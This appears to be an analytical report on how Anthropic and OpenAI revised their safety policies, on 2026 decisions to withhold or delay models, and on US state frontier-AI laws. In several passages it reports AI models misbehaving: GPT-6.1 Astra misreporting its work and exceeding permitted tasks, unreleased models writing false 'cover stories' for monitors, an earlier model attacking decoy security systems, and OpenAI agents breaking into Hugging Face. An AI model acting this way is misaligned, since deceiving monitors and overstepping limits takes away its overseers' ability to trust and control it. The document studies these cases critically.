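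The update also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Fortune understood this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

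These conditions rule out copying the least careful company. But OpenAI decides whether they are met, and "more protective" can mean only slightly so. If a rival's system blocks 50% of dangerous requests, an OpenAI system that blocks 60% satisfies that condition, even though it might fall far short of OpenAI's original standard.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 2.2, of May 2025, still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep risks below acceptable levels.

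The second version of the policy put this into practice through standards, sets of safeguards matched to capability thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold and Anthropic couldn't meet the required standard, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it had to withdraw the model from use. It also had to pause training of a more capable model until Anthropic's security was adequate for that model.

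The commitment was always conditional. A footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment. The policy now has a table with separate columns for Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes in the introduction that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

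The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry widens as the danger grows. For models that could help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its industry recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. For models that could stand in for world-leading specialists and help a well-funded team develop a new weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much stronger protection against theft, roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more types of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For AI that automates research, Anthropic says it can't make any unilateral guarantees about safety.

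Under Anthropic's previous policy, if a model could automate entry-level AI research, the company had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, two weeks before the policy changed, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but found that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. The old rule had begun to depend on close calls, though the timing doesn't show why Anthropic rewrote the policy.

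Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the new version at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Many readers still saw the policy as a firm promise to pause even if others didn't, and Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

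He is right about the small print, but that only partly answers the complaint. The old text required Anthropic to keep risk acceptable unless it invoked an exception and publicly admitted doing so. Under the new text, Anthropic must delay only if it first concludes that certain situations have arisen. When the evidence about competitors is ambiguous, the old rule required caution, while the new one mostly leaves the choice to Anthropic.

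### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, centers on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must assess the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat, which is the residual risk without any discount for what competitors are doing. It must then explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

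Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its section on misaligned models on eight claims. One is that a severe hidden flaw affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such a flaw existed. A reader can follow the reasoning, but these phrases don't set a level of risk above which Anthropic would have to withhold a model.

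Version 3.4 does not set such a level elsewhere either. It requires Anthropic to explain its risk-benefit judgement but contains no general rule that the company must stop if the benefits fall short. In practice, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make that decision. They approve each report and any deployment or development plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission.

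If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to argue from marginal risk, which is the argument easiest to abuse. However, the two executives can avoid them by deciding that the benefits justify the absolute risk, a conclusion that needs only their own approval.

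Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report for each release. When it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis can come up to 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, and its engineers may already be relying on the model during that time.

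Outside reviewers have some influence but can't stop a release. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and when the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The trust can also request one. Reviewers see an almost complete report and can publish their disagreements. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, but it doesn't yet have to wait for them before the board and trust conduct their own review. A separate annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but doesn't judge whether its decisions were good.

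Anthropic's employees are another check. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. If the public report described a danger as smaller than the full report did, many employees could notice.

The trust's independence is less secure than its role suggests. It can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), published when the company went public in November. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. They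 would all have to agree that preventing the delay was worth a public fight, but each founder holds shares worth more than $20 billion, which could give them a financial reason to oppose it.

### When Anthropic still has to delay

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the duty to pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's obligations then depend on the evidence about its competitors.

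| What the evidence shows | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
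| At least one competitor at that stage cannot show this | No duty to delay |
| Unclear | Use its best judgement |

Suppose Anthropic is a year ahead of everyone else and about to finish such a model, but can't yet show that it is safe. It must wait. If a competitor catches up six months later with a poorly protected model, Anthropic's duty to delay ends, even though its own model is no safer than before. If the competitor has instead shown that its model is safe, Anthropic must keep waiting until it can match that standard.

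Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard a competitor introduces, if Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, but it need not delay a release to do so. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in any other situation and says the company would "strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic's duty to delay depends on how it defines automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also find the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly contributed a lot to the change. Doubling means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each ordinarily triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, the doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9) per year. The new pace must be double both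 the pace Anthropic would expect without major help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

Anthropic tightened this last condition in July. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the usual ninefold, they have doubled its speed in the policy's sense. They fit two years of threefold progress into one, since 3 × 3 is 9. Under the new definition, this doesn't meet the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, whereas steady progress might continue without accelerating. The change is defensible, but it shows how a company can narrow its own duty to delay by changing a definition.

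On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. An earlier outside review by METR had put Anthropic close to the threshold, calculating that figures in the private version of its August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two.

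The November finding brings Appendix A closer to applying, because the duty to delay also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But the duty would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence of a lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will rarely be able to show that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and the duty will seldom apply.

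### Would a lone pause help?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is the collective-action problem mentioned earlier, that if one careful company pauses, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument works in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose three equally capable companies each serve a third of all users. The careful one adds 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe and the other two add 1 point each, for a total of 2.1 points. If the careful company withdraws its model and its users split evenly between the other two, each then serves half of all users and adds 1.5 points, so the pause raises the total to 3 points.

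The result depends on the other two companies staying careless. If one of them responds to the pause by adopting the careful company's safeguards, it adds only 0.15% and the total falls to 1.65%, lower than before the pause. The example also assumes that danger grows with the number of users. A terrorist looking for help would probably have gone to one of the careless companies already, so ordinary customers switching from the careful one might add very little risk.

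A pause also works better for a company with a clear lead. If its model can do something dangerous that no other model can, withholding it keeps that ability out of circulation, because users can't get it from a competitor. This is a good reason for Appendix A to require delay when Anthropic is ahead, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement as soon as one careless competitor catches up, because the others may still be deciding how careful to be.

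*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that other companies can be persuaded. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread when they help a company recruit staff and win customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If restraint spreads this way, a lone pause has more value than the argument for dropping it assumes. He adds that the effect is strongest for the leading company, which gives a company reason to stay near the front. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he supports slowing down.

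Exceptions based on competitors' conduct can also trigger one another, even if every company follows its own policy. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with weak protections. OpenAI could then relax its own safeguards, as long as they remained stronger than that company's. Both companies' conduct would make it harder for Anthropic to conclude that every competitor had contained the risk, and Google DeepMind could cite all three companies as evidence that others weren't adopting similar protocols.

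### Can a rule bind its author?

Critics object that a company isn't bound by a rule it can waive or rewrite. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer argues that Anthropic would never have to keep its earlier offer to slow down if every rival did the same, because at least one rival never will. He also objects that when Anthropic voluntarily postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January, outsiders had only the company's word for both dates, and Anthropic alone would decide when its safety work was good enough.

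The policy's history gives this objection some support. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to show the safety margin its policy called for. It disclosed these lapses and judged that they posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that needed its third-level safeguards, Anthropic removed the requirement that those safeguards stop sophisticated insiders.

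Anthropic gave a reason for each change, saying that rushed tests were less informative, that the science could not support a precise margin, and that a few employees able to steal a model were not the main danger at that stage. These reasons could all be correct, but a company learns which of its rules are badly designed and which are inconvenient at the same time, so an outsider can't easily tell which prompted a revision. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the trust, but the company can wait until the day a new version takes effect to publish it.

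In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, included the third version of the policy in a list of complaints about Anthropic, saying it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with examples of costly restraint, including strict filters on biology questions and a delay in releasing the Mythos model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these had cost the company a lot, but thought that other considerations had compelled it to act in several cases. He considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks its approach looks good if safety mostly requires competent, well-meaning work, but grim if the problem is harder than that.

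A company can also hold back a model when its rules don't require it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, although nothing in the policy's general procedure obliged it to. Anthropic has also replaced some of its hard commitments with public goals. One, set in February, was to find ways around its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. But missing a goal of this kind doesn't require Anthropic to withhold a model.

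California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but it can't necessarily enforce the promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and addresses the state's law in a separate, less well-known compliance document. Calvin complained that the compliance document is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

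Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its policy that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties, rather than the companies themselves, governed all frontier developers and decided whose safety arguments were adequate. A careful company would then not have to choose between pausing alone and continuing because its competitors haven't paused.

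## Release decisions in 2026 that tested those rules

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed at least four decisions to restrict, delay or withhold models for safety reasons. OpenAI cited its written release rule to explain one of them, the decision on GPT-6 Astra. In the other cases, neither company cited a rule that required the decision.

| Model | Decision | Did a written rule force it? |
|---|---|---|
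| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April: access for selected partners only | No, by Anthropic's own account |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1–3 September: release after a delay, with the strongest cyber functions restricted | It required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI judged when they were strong enough |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September: October release shelved | Not on the reasons OpenAI gave |
| Anthropic's new advanced models | 30 November: general release paused | No |

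### Claude Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability can help defenders repair software, but also help attackers break in before the repair. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to a small number of organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, in a program called Project Glasswing.

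Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to sell the model to anyone. In a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its test results, the company wrote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not from cyberattacks, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The case is good evidence that a company will voluntarily hold back a valuable model, but it also shows that the policy missed the danger Anthropic was most worried about.

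Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but that conclusion depended on how it read the threshold. A model crosses it by giving "significant help" to capable teams trying to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already do this, because they make such teams more productive in general. It instead took the threshold to mean help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording. Experts found the model strong at combining published knowledge but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. In a trial with biology PhD graduates, nobody produced a catastrophic plan without critical shortcomings.

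Anthropic's reading is sensible, since a threshold that every useful chatbot crosses can't distinguish the dangerous ones. But the company was still choosing between two meanings of a rule that applies to itself. The choice mattered little here because the third version of the policy doesn't forbid release when a model crosses this threshold.

Anthropic found that the model's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, but attributed the jump to causes other than AI speeding up its research. It therefore concluded that the model had not crossed the automated research threshold either, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

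The public could read the test results but couldn't try the model. Outside groups, including government organizations, tested it for Anthropic. Anthropic admitted that late in its evaluations it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before giving them access, Anthropic held its first review of whether a model might damage internal systems, which lasted 24 hours.

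Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's model was the first since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public entirely. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it didn't know what effects cheap machine-written text would have, and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had a more specific reason, because it had already seen its model break into widely used software.

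An unauthorized group got around Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos the day the company announced the model, according to Tech Trenches. The restrictions were also temporary. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that in June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and kept back Mythos 5, the version without them. Amodei later estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

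### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's written rule had more influence on its decision about Astra. After a few days of internal tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

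By 1 September OpenAI was convinced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, it built an attack that took effect when a well-protected browser opened a single file. The attack escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer itself.

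To meet the framework's standard of sufficiently minimized risk, OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm: people might use it for attacks, or it might take harmful actions without authorization.

For misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate was therefore about a fifth of Sol's. OpenAI also uses filters and monitors high-risk accounts more closely, but its announcement doesn't estimate how many attacks would still succeed against the refusals, filters and monitoring combined.

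To test for unauthorized action, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment. The environment included decoys, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a separate test where an automatic reviewer rejected an action, Astra never tried to get around the rejection. These are strong results if Astra behaves the same way outside tests.

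OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient. On 3 September it opened Astra to a limited set of organizations and said that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, its access program for defensive security work. The company also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

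The rule gave OpenAI a reason to delay, and the delay appears to have been sincere. But the rule didn't determine how long the delay would last or which functions to restrict. Under the framework's "sufficiently minimize" standard, the release could have come in August or not until 2027, depending on when OpenAI was satisfied.

The framework's rule on development required OpenAI to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed this rule. OpenAI stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

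All of this may have complied with the framework. The duty to halt might not apply when OpenAI merely "cannot rule out" a Critical rating, and the company may have settled on the necessary safeguards before it resumed. But the announcement gives no date for the final rating or for when OpenAI specified the safeguards, so outsiders can't check whether it complied.

They can check the published test results for changes, because OpenAI (2026) keeps a log of revisions in Astra's system card. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI logged that it had updated some of the alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as intended, and had added Astra's results on the new versions. The log makes it harder for the company to replace its evidence unnoticed, though it doesn't let anyone rerun the tests.

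### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for respecting such limits, so an improvement in one version doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in the next.

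The new model was more persistent, an improvement that may help explain the problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model gave up on unfinished tasks less often, but sometimes carried on without asking the user and turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it work through obstacles.

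Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described safety as involving a trade-off. If GPT-6.1 Astra was also Critical in cybersecurity, the framework would have required OpenAI to minimize the risk of unauthorized actions, and the worse results might have meant that OpenAI had failed to do so. But in the published remarks Jain didn't present the decision as required by the framework. By Jain's account, OpenAI used its discretion and applied a standard that it hasn't published in a form others could apply.

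The public had much less information than with the first Astra. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the report didn't identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the evaluations' names and scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model fell far short of the standard or just missed it, or whether OpenAI would hold back another model with the same results.

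The decision is also weaker evidence than it appears that OpenAI sacrificed revenue for safety. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, so OpenAI might have delayed the release even if it cared only about keeping customers. Mythos Preview is a clearer example of such a sacrifice, because many customers would have paid for the abilities that made it dangerous.

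The two Astra decisions also suggest why restricted access works better against some dangers than others. When the danger is that criminals will use a model, the developer can reduce it by choosing customers carefully, and trusted defenders can repair software in the meantime. Vetting customers does much less against a model that exceeds its instructions, since it could do that while working for an honest user. Retraining the model addresses that fault directly. OpenAI shelved the planned release but intended to investigate what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

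### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced the pause on general releases and the delay of at least six weeks to the next model's early training. Eadicicco reports that he called the training delay a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff onto safety and security work and to set up computers that better protect model weights from theft.

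The policy's remaining duty to delay probably does not explain the training delay. Anthropic disclosed that delay in its stock-market prospectus on 26 October, as Tech Trenches points out, two weeks before it told securities regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The announcement came 20 days after that report. The duty could explain the release pause, which also came after the report, but it depends on what competitors are doing as well as on the threshold.

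Tech Trenches complains that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the delay. The prospectus partly answers this, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The blog also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime: Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

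A company can reasonably release models it considers safe while holding back more capable ones, so that record doesn't show that the pause is meaningless. But it limits what anyone can infer about the pause's cost. The pause on general release lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its filters against misuse, and Anthropic hasn't tied that judgment to a test score others could track.

Anthropic added a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. This is a small limit on internal deployment, and it has a fixed length, which most of the company's commitments lack. But the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides which experiments count as safety work.

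### Unsafe release and broken rules

In late 2026, Mills reported employees' concerns in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. They also said some of the models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

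These serious claims concern the models' danger and the executives' motives, not whether either company released a model that its policy required it to withhold. Because the rules leave so much to executives' judgment, an employee could think a release reckless and still conclude that it complied.

A documented breach would require a rule with a fixed meaning, evidence that the company didn't meet it, and a release that went ahead anyway. It remains unsettled whether Anthropic's reading of its novel-weapons threshold and OpenAI's continued work on Astra in August complied with the rules. In both cases, the company interprets the rule and is the only one with all the evidence.

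In response to Mills, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited the delayed training.

Mills also reported a debate about whether companies should stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally, perhaps giving outsiders access through products for particular fields such as science. This extreme form of restricted access would keep the models away from criminals, but the companies' own staff would still be relying on systems they had trouble controlling. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

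### Counting only what companies disclose

These decisions show that developers sometimes withhold a model for safety reasons, but they can't show how often developers do so when they should. Working that out would require knowing how many models gave worrying results, including those that a company released anyway or dropped without an announcement.

Suppose one company gets worrying test results on ten models and withholds two, while another gets them on two and withholds both. If each announces only the models it withholds, their public records look the same, even though the first company released eight models with worrying results.

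Without the Hugging Face attack, the public might never have learned about at least one unreleased model. Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI model, which the company hasn't publicly named, played a key role in the attack and that OpenAI had since deactivated it.

It's unclear which way the missing cases would shift the record. Companies gain from publicizing restraint, and Tech Trenches argues that this year's warnings about dangerous AI repeatedly coincided with product launches and fundraising, though its author says he can't prove that anyone timed them. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the November announcement, but an index was adding the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the pause. But a company might also describe a safety delay as an ordinary schedule change to avoid alarming customers. OpenAI announced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a day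 before its annual developer conference, an inconvenient time to admit that a new model had got worse at following instructions.

The record also over-represents companies that publish a lot. Every case here comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, partly because they release system cards and explain some of their decisions. A developer that published no test results or planned release dates would not appear here, whether it had withheld its most dangerous model or put it on sale.

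## Laws that hold a developer to its published framework

Three US states, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Illinois law closely tracks the other two, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state-level model. Under that model, companies largely decide for themselves what their frameworks commit them to do.

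### What a developer must write, publish and report

The framework duty applies only to what the laws call "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects. These include the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased weights, and its review of those safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, but the law doesn't prescribe any threshold, safeguard, or level of acceptable risk.

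A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Because the report and the model can appear together, outsiders may have no chance to object before release. A large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

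Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents are not known to have physically hurt anyone when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so whether OpenAI would have to report that attack probably depends on whether they deceived it in this way.

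SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced tests it never ran would therefore violate the law, but one that made an honest and understandable mistake in counting the results would not.

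### What New York and Illinois add

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
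| Compulsory annual audit | No | No | From 2028 |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This version is weaker than the bill legislators passed in June 2025, which would have banned some releases. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

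The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the same ten subjects. A framework made up of general phrases should therefore be easier to challenge in New York than in California. The act also creates an office, funded by the developers, that can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could plausibly specify how much detail is enough. It probably could not set a maximum level of risk, because the act contains no such limit to implement. From 2028, however, it will publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law.

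Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit, which the other two laws lack (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require auditors to read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

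If a framework requires two teams to test a model's biology skills before release and only one does so, an auditor with the test records could find the violation, which a reader of the developer's public summary might never notice. But if both teams tested the model and the framework allowed release despite alarming results, the auditor would have to report that the developer had complied.

While considering the bill, legislators postponed its effective date from 2027 to 2028, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5. They also clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic. Some duties still begin in 2027, but lawyers disagree about which. Wilson Sonsini (2026) wrote that most of the law takes effect in 2027, whereas National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives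 2028 for frameworks, audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

### What counts as a violation, and who may sue

A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. New York's law lists the same violations, and Illinois adds failing to get the audit. Only large developers face penalties for these violations. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must still report incidents, but these provisions don't penalize it for failing to do so.

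In all three states, the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, enforces the law. People injured by a model can't sue the developer under these laws for breaking its framework, though they may have claims under other laws.

Under California's SB 53, employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. If the company retaliates, they can sue and ask a court for an immediate order to stop it. A developer that violates its framework can be fined, but the law provides for no other court order of that kind, so it offers no way to have the model withdrawn. The model would stay on sale even after a proven violation, unless the company removed it or the state found another legal basis for acting.

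### A permissive framework, followed exactly

In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework bars release only if a model gives usable help with a chemical weapon in more than half of test attempts. The developer's new model does so in 40 of 100 attempts. The developer publishes that result and releases the model, and a small group then uses it to make a nerve agent that injures 60 people.

The developer has not violated SB 53, even though its model contributed to the kind of harm the law defines as catastrophic. It published a framework on all ten subjects, followed it, and described its test results truthfully. Its remaining duty is to report the attack within 15 days.

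An Attorney General who wanted to sue could argue that the document doesn't meet SB 53's definition of a framework. The law defines one as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a standard this loose arguably mitigates very little. But the argument would be much weaker if the developer also had some filters and a security team. The Attorney General could also look for a misleading statement, such as a claim that the model was safe, but would struggle to find one if the developer had openly reported 40 successes in 100.

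The legislature wrote in its statement of purpose that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". That sentence may help a court interpret the law, but the sections that impose duties don't require developers to take due care when deciding whether to release a model.

New York would require the developer to explain its lax standard in more detail, and an Illinois auditor would confirm that the developer had followed it, but neither state's law would make the standard stricter. Few companies would want to publish a limit as embarrassing as 50 in 100, but a promise to release only models whose risks are "adequately mitigated" could permit the same release without looking reckless.

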